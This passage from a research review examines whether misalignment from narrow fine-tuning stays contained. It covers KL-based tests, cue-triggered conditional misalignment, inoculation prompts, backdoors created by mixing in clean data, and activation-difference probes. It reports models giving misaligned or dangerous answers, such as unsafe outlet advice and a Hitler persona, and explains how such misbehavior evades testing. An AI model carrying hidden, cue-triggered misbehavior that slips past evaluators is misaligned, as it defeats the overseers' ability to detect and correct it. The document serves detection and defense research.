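Routing during fine-tuning also can't isolate what the model learned earlier. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested this with hazardous knowledge in a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge after the researchers deleted the designated subnetworks. Masking keeps new examples from changing the other parameters but doesn't remove what those parameters already contain. The persona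 subspace also existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf found it in the original model and could produce misaligned answers from that model without any fine-tuning. Deleting the routed parameters would remove what the fine-tune added but leave that subspace available to later fine-tuning.

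## What a model's outputs would have to show

Containment is a property of a model with all its parameters in place, so the evidence for it has to come from the model's answers. A test needs a way to choose prompts outside the fine-tuning domain and a measure of how much the answers to them change.

### A distance between two models' answers

Write P₀(y | x) for the probability that the original model gives the answer y to a prompt x, and P₁(y | x) for the same probability under the fine-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

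KL(x) = Σ_y P₁(y | x) log [ P₁(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ]

The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is zero when both models give every answer with the same probability, and large when the fine-tuned model often gives answers that the original would almost never give. There are too many possible answers to compute it exactly, but anyone with both sets of weights can estimate it by sampling answers from the fine-tuned model, computing each answer's log-probability under both models, and averaging the differences.

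A fine-tune is then contained to within a tolerance ε if

KL(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x outside D.

This criterion also limits misbehavior. Suppose the original model gives a misaligned answer to x with probability p₀ and the fine-tuned model with probability p₁. Sorting answers into "misaligned" and "other" can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so

p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≤ KL(x)

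If p₀ is 0.1% and the divergence is 0.05 nats, p₁ can be at most about 2.3%. The bound holds for any definition of "misaligned", including one nobody thought of during testing.

Testers cannot measure the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on every prompt. In practice, they average it over a sample, and a small average can hide a severe change on a few prompts. Suppose fine-tuning affects one prompt in 10,000. On that prompt, the model now always gives an answer that the original gave one time in a million. The divergence there is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.0014 nats.

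A harmless change in style can produce a large divergence. If the fine-tuned model starts every answer with "Certainly", and the original did so 1% of the time, the divergence is log(100), or 4.6 nats, on every prompt. The average is over 3,000 times as high as in the first case, although the answers are otherwise the same.

A workable compromise is to divide outside prompts into classes, such as requests for summaries or questions about family conflicts, and set a limit for each class C:

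max_C E_{x∼C}[KL(x)] ≤ ε

This would catch even a small change that affects a whole class of prompts, but it would miss changes that affect only a few prompts within a class, and changes in any class the testers left out.

### Choosing the prompts and the baseline

Testers also have to decide where the training domain ends. Domingues and colleagues sorted their 3,202 test items into 15 subjects to exclude items on each model's training subject. For example, a request for malware is excluded when testing a model trained on insecure code but included when testing one trained on bad medical advice.

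Some researchers call a change emergent misalignment only if both the question and the harmful content of the answer lie outside the training domain. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an account of a class project at Georgia Tech, makes a similar distinction. If a model trained on risky financial advice gives more of that advice when someone asks what it wishes for, the post treats this as overfitting. It is still a failure of containment, because the question had nothing to do with finance. A study can therefore correctly report little emergent misalignment in a model whose misbehavior isn't contained.

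The students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, including customer support, fiction and database queries. With the usual prompt, the judge rated some answers as misaligned because the model had replied to a serious question with a story or a database query. When the students described the training data to the judge and told it to look only for a generally misaligned persona, it rated fewer answers as misaligned. That correction makes sense for counting emergent misalignment, but a test of containment should keep the discarded answers and report them separately. In one, the customer-support model assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The students attribute this to lost knowledge, but the advice is dangerous whatever the cause.

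A harmless fine-tune provides a baseline for such changes. Domingues and colleagues trained their matching controls with the same settings and random seed as the harmful models. Testers could measure how far each model diverges from the original on each class of prompts. If both diverge by 4.6 nats, a shared change in format is a likely explanation, and if only the harmful one does, the bad answers probably caused the difference. A divergence explained by format is still a change in the model's behavior.

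Li and colleagues found that misbehavior fades gradually with distance from the training data, so testers should use prompts that cover the whole range of distances and report the results separately for each. Testers can measure distance in the original model's activations, which lets them choose the prompts before they fine-tune. They should vary the task as well as the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* is a good example, with 400 test prompts for each of its 12 combinations of subject and task, plus 240 general prompts that each model answered four times.

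The trained behavior needs its own score. Without one, a low rate of broad misalignment could mean only that the model learned very little. The low rate could also hide harm the model did learn, since broad misbehavior fades before the trained behavior in Zhou and Rodolà's merges. Refusals also need a separate count, because a model that refused every question outside the training domain would have a misalignment rate of zero even though its behavior there had changed completely.

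### How much a score of zero proves

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 2,100 questions from outside its fine-tuning domain and none of the answers is misaligned. If each answer has an independent probability p of being misaligned, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/2,100, so the 95% upper bound on the misalignment rate is about 0.14%. When none of n independent answers is misaligned, the bound is roughly 3/n.

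But answers to the same prompt are not independent. Suppose the 2,100 answers come from 83 prompts, with about 25 answers each. In the extreme case, either all of a prompt's answers are misaligned or none are, so repeating the prompt adds no information. The test then has 83 independent units, and the bound is 3/83, or 3.6%.

Most tests fall between these extremes. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the effective sample size is

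n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For ρ = 0.1, the 2,100 answers are equivalent to about 610 independent ones, and the bound is 0.5%. Using 2,100 different prompts once each would avoid this loss.

The bound rises further if the judge misses misaligned answers. If it catches only 70% of them, 0.14% becomes 0.2% and 3.6% becomes 5.2%. Such misses are a realistic concern, since human and judge scores for 200 answers in Li and colleagues' study had a correlation of only 0.60.

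These bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the sample. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that triggers the misbehavior, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 3% chance of including such a prompt. If the claim is about a training method rather than a single model, the sample size is the number of training runs. Three clean runs out of three are compatible with a method that fails in up to 63% of runs.

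### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behavior looks acceptable. Each remedy lowered the misalignment rate on the eight usual questions, often to nearly zero. But misaligned answers came back when the researchers added a cue that resembled the training data, an effect they call conditional misalignment.

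| Training data | Model | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Request for a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Request for a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Request for a Python string | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of preparing a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

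Diluting the insecure code did little to reduce conditional misalignment in GPT-4o. With the cue, the misalignment rate was 25.0% at 90% insecure code and almost as high at 20%. In GPT-4.1, the rate was 31.2% at 20% insecure code and 43.3% at 90%. Even at 5% insecure code, some misalignment remained when the prompt asked for a Python string.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, the GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so an ordinary honesty check would have found no problem.

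Later training on harmless chat worked much better than mixing. The remaining 0.4% is roughly ten misaligned answers in 2,400, and in the GPT-4o checkpoint examined closely, misalignment was substantial on only two of the eight questions. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers, so the effect, though small, is probably real.

Betley and colleagues found that educational requests for insecure code prevent broad misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues found an exception. They used the same data and placed the eight questions within a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the note was only 0.3%.

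Inoculation prompting is a more deliberate version of the same idea. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model learns to connect the behavior with the instruction. They leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing it as malicious and evil. Afterwards, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also produced misaligned answers, which they didn't in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

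In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from its training data to take on Hitler's identity when a question asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this when the prompt was absent at test time, but when it was present the rate was close to 100%. A prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many answers. Results varied widely between training runs. Under the same prompt, some models were at 0% and others at 90%. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts that closely resembled it triggered the persona.

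Two changes to the training data reduced misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with that prompt, 21.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% were if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

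None of these models is contained, because the misbehavior is still broad when the cue is present. A question about gender roles is not a coding task, even if it asks for the answer to be formatted as a Python string. These failures are easy to miss because a tester who doesn't know what was in the training data would have little chance of guessing the right cue.

Saxena (2026) found in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* that conditional misalignment doesn't require harmless training data. Saxena trained three models only on bad medical advice, and each training prompt asked for the answer between a start tag and an end tag. On the eight general questions, 0.0% to 1.0% of answers were misaligned without that request and 12.2% to 22.8% with it. Qwen2.5-14B still had misalignment rates of 10.0% and 11.2% when the request was reworded. Saxena calls this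 "semantic containment", but the misalignment is mostly confined to prompts that include such a request, rather than to medical questions.

The near-zero rates come from 400 answers per model to only eight questions. If each question counts as one observation, a result of zero is compatible with misaligned answers on up to 31% of similar questions. The separation was much weaker for financial data, where Qwen gave misaligned answers 16.25% of the time without the request and 40% with it.

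### Clean data can create a backdoor

Besides hiding misbehavior, mixing in harmless data can create conditional misbehavior that the harmful data alone would hardly have produced, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking in low-stakes tasks, each with an inoculation prompt. The harmless examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

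When all the examples were harmful, 6.7% of answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% were harmful, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but was 4.5% under the ordinary assistant prompt. The inoculation-prompt rates are each run's highest during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect, but this is also true of the all-harmful runs.

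In a simpler experiment, researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

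Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the harmful examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so the training data can't show which of them goes with the trait. The model attributes the trait mostly to the task, which is the larger feature and therefore needs a smaller change in the weights. Questions outside the task then show little effect. Clean examples with the same task but no cue rule out the task as the explanation, so the model attributes the trait to the cue instead. The share of the trait that appears on unrelated prompts with the cue is

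L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of harmful and clean examples, and q is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 harmful ones raises L from 0.03 to 0.76.

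The formula also predicts that clean data matters more when it resembles the harmful data, and the reward-hacking experiment supports this. Replacing the matching clean examples with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with math problems lowered it to 6.0%. But the formula doesn't explain why enough harmful data can teach the trait without any clean data. That happened with Gemma-3-4b-it at about 50,000 examples, and it may also be why Saxena's models needed no clean data.

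The experiments used small models and data the researchers designed for the purpose, so how often this happens in ordinary training is unknown. They do show that training on a dataset by itself isn't enough to test it. A developer who found no misbehavior after training on the harmful examples would have to test again after adding the clean ones, with the cue in the prompts.

### Penalties on outputs, features and weights

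Instead of testing for containment afterwards, developers can try to train for it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defenses that act on a model's outputs, its activations and its weights. The output penalty adds a KL term to the usual training loss:

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀)

L_CE is the error in predicting the training answers, θ₀ is the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The feature penalty replaces the KL term with the squared distance between the two models' residual streams at every fifth layer. The weight defense, SafeLoRA, works after training and without a penalty. It projects some of the adapter's matrices onto the difference between the chat model's weights and its weights before alignment training. Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding 5% harmless data. In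 one version, they chose examples to which an aligned model assigns high probability and a misaligned model assigns low probability.

The table gives misalignment rates for Qwen2.5-7B on 24 general questions and on held-out questions from the training domain. Each rate comes from one training run.

| Defense | Medical data, general | Medical data, in domain | Code data, general | Code data, in domain |
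|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| Output penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| Feature penalty | 20.2% | 51.3% | 3.6% | 53.0% |
| Weight projection | 5.8% | 33.1% | 2.2% | 33.7% |
| 5% harmless data | 4.4% | 52.0% | 0.6% | 51.7% |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.5% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 52.8% |

The output penalty greatly reduced broad misbehavior, but it also weakened the trained behavior. With a penalty three times as strong, none of the medical model's answers to general questions were misaligned, but only 6.6% of its answers to medical questions were, so it had hardly learned the task. Scaling down a harmful update also removes broad misbehavior before the trained behavior, so part of the penalty's effect may come from the model learning less overall.

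The penalty can also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, such as plus meaning times. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the output penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. The penalty did not lower accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little ability (44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without).

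The feature penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1, so it may have been too weak. A more selective constraint can work. *BLOCK-EM*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a small set of features that control the misbehavior and then discourages training from strengthening them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains without lowering performance on the trained task.

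Mixing in selected harmless data gave the best combination of low broad misbehavior and intact trained behavior in the 7-billion-parameter model. At 32 billion parameters, it left 7.9% of general answers misaligned after medical training, compared with 2.5% for the output penalty and 35.4% with no defense. But mixing in harmless data left strong conditional misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues note the similarity and suggest that the selected data could hide misbehavior in the same way.

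The output penalty resembles the KL criterion for containment, but Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the training data, which lies inside the domain, while containment concerns prompts outside it. Any improvement on general questions is therefore a side effect, and the loss could stay low even if answers to some outside prompts changed completely. Whether output penalties leave conditional misalignment is unknown, because the 24 test questions are not designed to include cues from the training data and Dubiński and colleagues didn't test these penalties.

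The effect may not last through further training either. Kaczér and colleagues describe a related study in which training with a KL penalty produced a narrowly misaligned model, but a small amount of further training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned. Developers could instead target containment directly by computing the penalty on prompts outside the narrow domain. This would still constrain the model only on prompts similar to those used for the penalty, so the test would need different prompts, including questions with the wording and format of the harmful data.

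## What internal activations would have to show

Output tests can only find misbehavior that one of the test prompts triggers. Activations may reveal a change earlier, on prompts whose answers still look normal. Suppose, as in the earlier example of merging two harmful updates, that an answer becomes harmful when the total push toward harm exceeds 1, and that a fine-tune adds a push of 0.75 on general questions. The answers stay acceptable until a cue adds another 0.3. A tester who never tries that cue would still have a warning if they could measure the push of 0.75 inside the model.

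The quantity to measure is the shift in the residual stream on a prompt x,

δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_pre(x)

where h_pre and h_ft are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model at the same layer and token. If δ(x) is zero after the last layer, and fine-tuning left the output layer alone, both models give the next token the same probabilities. Any change in the answers must therefore come with a change in the activations. The reverse doesn't hold, because later layers can ignore a shift, cancel it or turn it into a harmless change of wording. Testers also have to compute δ(x) prompt by prompt, so they still have to choose the right prompts.

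### Measured, decodable and causal differences

A claim about activations can mean that a difference exists, that people can read something from it, or that it affects what the model does.

A measured difference shows only that δ(x) isn't zero, which is true after almost any training. As with output tests, the baseline is a matching harmless fine-tune.

A difference is decodable if someone can work out from it what the model learned, as Paul did with probes that identified the training objective at every layer. A claim of decoding also needs the harmless control. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors (hidden behaviors that a phrase or topic in the prompt switches on) in a 4-billion-parameter model and tried to read them from the differences between the original and fine-tuned versions. For each backdoor, they also trained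 a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Comparison with the controls showed that two apparent detections were only signs of fine-tuning. Even a difference that passes this check may have no effect, since activations can carry information that no later layer uses.

A difference is causal if removing or inserting it changes the answers more than an equally large change elsewhere would. Removal tests whether the fine-tuned model's misbehavior depends on the difference, and insertion tests whether the difference is enough to make the original model misbehave. Nadaf's persona subspace passed both tests, although removing it was much less effective once a model had learned to misbehave.

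### Traces on the first words of unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports decodable differences on text unrelated to the training data. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the change in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Five tokens barely establish a topic, so the average mostly reflects what fine-tuning adds regardless of topic.

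The study covered 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad tips for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six gave bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

The researchers turned an average shift into words by inserting it into a short prompt on which the model normally repeats a word, then recording the tokens the model predicted instead. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At whichever of the five positions gave the most relevant tokens, a judge model rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 as relevant to the training data, depending on the organism and model. Decoding either model's average activations instead of the difference between them gave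 far fewer relevant tokens. Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA, so the traces don't come from the adapter format.

The researchers also added an enlarged copy of the shift to the fine-tuned model while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

They then gave the decoded words and sample answers to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the training objective without seeing the data. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. This standard was lenient, since naming medicine as the topic was enough for a medical organism. When the standard required more specific details, the figures fell to 30% and 1%.

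To find out whether the shift affects predictions, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average shift δ̄ with the original model's:

h̃ = P h_pre + (I − P) h_ft, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The researchers tried this on three small models trained on false facts. Prediction error rose on the training documents in all three and fell on unrelated text in two. The shift therefore helped the models predict their training data but made two of them worse at predicting unrelated text, which the researchers interpret as overfitting.

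The control makes this result more convincing. The researchers used the difference between the original model's activations at two random points in chat data, which probably lies in directions the model uses. A random vector would have been too weak a control, because a model may ignore most directions in its residual stream. Replacing activations along the chat-data differences had little effect, except in the third model, where replacement along any direction was disruptive.

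Adding 4,000 unrelated, ordinary texts to a training set of 40,000 false-fact documents made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 added, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point grading scale. In one model, the smallest addition removed the readable trace completely, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

### A leak or an artifact

The traces look like a direct failure of containment, since the fine-tune changes activations on text unrelated to its subject. They also affect the model's outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) used only the scores that two models give to possible next tokens on generic text, and it picked out words about cake baking and cats for models fine-tuned on those subjects. Those models would fail a strict enough KL criterion for containment, even if their conversation seems normal.

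But a slightly higher probability for "cake" at the start of a web page does no harm, and the steering demonstrations worked only with an enlarged shift. The trace could be an inert artifact of training on thousands of very similar examples. This would explain why mixing in other data weakens it, and why ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace.

The misaligned organisms show that neither reading settles the safety question. When Minder and colleagues retrained the medical, financial and sports models with unrelated chat mixed in, the traces weakened but the misbehavior persisted. The misalignment rate depended much more on the subject of the bad advice than on the mixing, so the strength of the trace is a poor predictor of how far misbehavior spreads. Chat training gives an even stronger reason not to rely on the trace, because it changes how a model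 answers almost every prompt. The researchers didn't have the data for those chat models and had to judge relevance from a general description, but a missing trace still can't establish containment.

Whether a trace does damage also depends on the model. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In 3-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on biomedical, food and satellite images, the average shift was about as large on blank images or random noise as on real images. Biomedical training lowered accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 55.0% to 34.7%. Subtracting 60% of the shift in eight layers raised accuracy to 45.7%, recovering 54% of the loss.

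The food model had a stronger peak shift than the biomedical model (0.586 against 0.452, relative to the size of the activations), yet its accuracy had fallen by only 2.5 points, and subtracting the shift made little difference. In another model family, Llama-3.2-Vision, Zeng and colleagues found a comparable biomedical trace, but subtracting it recovered only 2% of the lost accuracy. They attribute this to how that architecture feeds image information into the network.

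Minder and colleagues examined Qwen fine-tunes on the same three subjects, using text alone, and found almost no readable trace. A shift can therefore affect behavior even if it is hard to decode, or be large and have almost no effect. Only a causal test can distinguish a harmful leak from an artifact, and the result may differ between models.

### How matched controls change a result

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. For each model, Syed averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at the last layer over 115 prompts, then subtracted this direction while the fine-tuned model answered. Syed measured the outcome as the number of answers that contained code or referred to insecure code, rather than as a judged misalignment rate,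 even though only 15 of the prompts were about coding.

| Model | Answers with code, of 115 | After subtracting the model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 |

The directions removed 21 to 51 code answers. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal directions of the same length changed at most 2 of the 115. The result for Gemma is less clear, because one random direction, the first, had at least half the effect of the real one, though three others did not.

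Syed then tried to convert directions from one model family to another, using a linear map fitted by regression to predict one model's activations from another's. Six of the 12 converted directions reduced the number of code answers, by 13 to 46. Qwen's direction lowered Llama's count from 79 to 33. This is not strong evidence that the two families share a misalignment direction, because a random direction had at least half the effect of the converted one in all six cases, and an orthogonal direction did in five.

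Given the controls, the 46 answers removed by a borrowed direction show only that disturbing Llama's last layer reduces code answers, although without controls they would have seemed better evidence than the 21 removed by Gemma's own direction. Syed suggests that Llama, the receiving model, is sensitive to disturbance in general. The converted directions may also have been longer than Llama's own direction, since random directions matched to Llama's own had almost no effect on Llama.

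Even the within-model result is stronger evidence for removing the direction than for adding it. Adding the direction to the original models raised the number of code answers from 4 to 14 in Qwen and left it at 4 in the other three. Syed also trained a Qwen model on secure code and found that its activations could be distinguished from the original's no better than chance, compared with 99.6% accuracy for insecure code. This is the right kind of control, but the result needs repeating. The absence of a shift is surprising because Nghiem and colleagues found large shifts after some harmless fine-tuning.

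### How an activation test can mislead

A failed search may only mean that the probe was poor. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), a classifier trained on labeled examples identified the subject of fine-tunes on datasets it had never seen. Another study had missed this information when it grouped models without labels, probably because the models differed more in other ways. The choice of layer also matters. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) made Qwen3.5-27B broadly misaligned by adding a direction to its activations, but the same method had almost no effect at layers 24 and 25.

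Some researchers compare two models by training a dictionary of features on both jointly, then looking for features that only one model uses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that training the dictionary can itself produce part of the apparent difference. In a toy model whose true features were known, the effect appeared when the dictionary was small relative to the number of features and disappeared when it was much larger.

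If a behavior has several possible causes, removing one may not stop it. When Minder and colleagues projected the average shifts out of a middle layer throughout training, substantial traces still formed. An intervention can also work without removing the cause. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an honesty direction taken from Llama-3.3-70B before any harmful training. Adding it to a version trained on risky financial advice lowered the misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the steering method. Fine-tuning had not introduced this direction, so adding it may only have counteracted the harmful change.

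Another problem is that large interventions push activations outside the range in which the model works normally. When Nadaf injected the persona direction beyond the highest usable dose, most answers became incoherent, which made the misalignment rate appear to fall. Of the answers that were still coherent at the next dose, 87% were misaligned. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, subtracting 120% of the biomedical shift left accuracy at only 3%.

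Testing only one random direction can also be misleading. One of Zeng and colleagues' random directions raised accuracy to 46.7%, slightly above the best result for the real shift. Across three random directions at that strength, accuracy averaged 38.6%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If they had tested only the direction that reached 46.7%, they might have concluded that any direction would work.

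### A medical fine-tune claimed to be contained

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical advice, discovers that much of the advice was bad, and claims that the damage stays within medicine. This claim means both that the model's answers to non-medical questions have not changed and that no cue could bring out a hidden change.

Testers need the original model and several versions fine-tuned on good medical advice with the same prompts and settings. They also need a model that is known to fail, such as a released medical organism, because a procedure that misses the problem there can't clear another model.

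| Test | Comparison | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs outside medicine, with and without cues from the training data | Original model and good-advice models | KL divergence above the agreed limit for any class of prompts, or more misaligned answers than the original gives |
| Size of the shift toward misaligned answers on outside prompts | Good-advice models | A reliably larger shift than good advice produces |
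| Decoding the shift on outside prompts | Good-advice models, with the labels hidden | Readers can reliably pick out the bad-advice model |
| Removing the medical shift on outside prompts | Equally large changes along other directions the model uses | Answers move back toward the original's more than under the controls |
| Adding a misalignment direction in small doses | Original model and good-advice models | Misaligned answers appear at a lower dose |

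A failed output test directly refutes the first part of the claim, while a measured or decodable difference in activations can refute only the second. Testers would still need a causal test to know whether that difference matters. They should run another round of output tests on the prompts with the largest activation shifts, since those are the most likely to produce bad answers.

For the removal test, testers can use the replacement formula above with a shift computed on medical prompts. Finding no change outside medicine counts in the developer's favor only if the same replacement changes the answers to medical questions. If it doesn't, the testers probably have the wrong direction or layer. They should repeat the test at several layers and with several control directions, and discard results at any strength that makes the answers incoherent.

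The dose comparison adapts Nadaf's reconstitution test, which measures how easily misbehavior returns. In the example with a threshold of 1, the original model needs an added push of 1 before it gives a harmful answer. A fine-tuned model with a hidden push of 0.75 needs only 0.25. Testers could therefore detect the hidden push without guessing the cue that would reveal it, provided the model responds to the direction they add. If both models need the same dose, testers should try other directions before accepting the claim.

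The medical model that Haseeb and Tahir trained fails the output test because it often gave misaligned answers to general questions. Activation evidence can therefore only help explain the failure, and so far it explains part of it. Replacing the outputs of the five chosen attention heads lowered the misalignment rate by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads did (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). The same replacement in a model trained on good medical advice barely changed its preference between fixed aligned and misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to matter for the harmful model in particular, but more than half of its misbehavior remains after they are replaced. A developer who checked and restored only those five heads could still release a broadly misaligned model.
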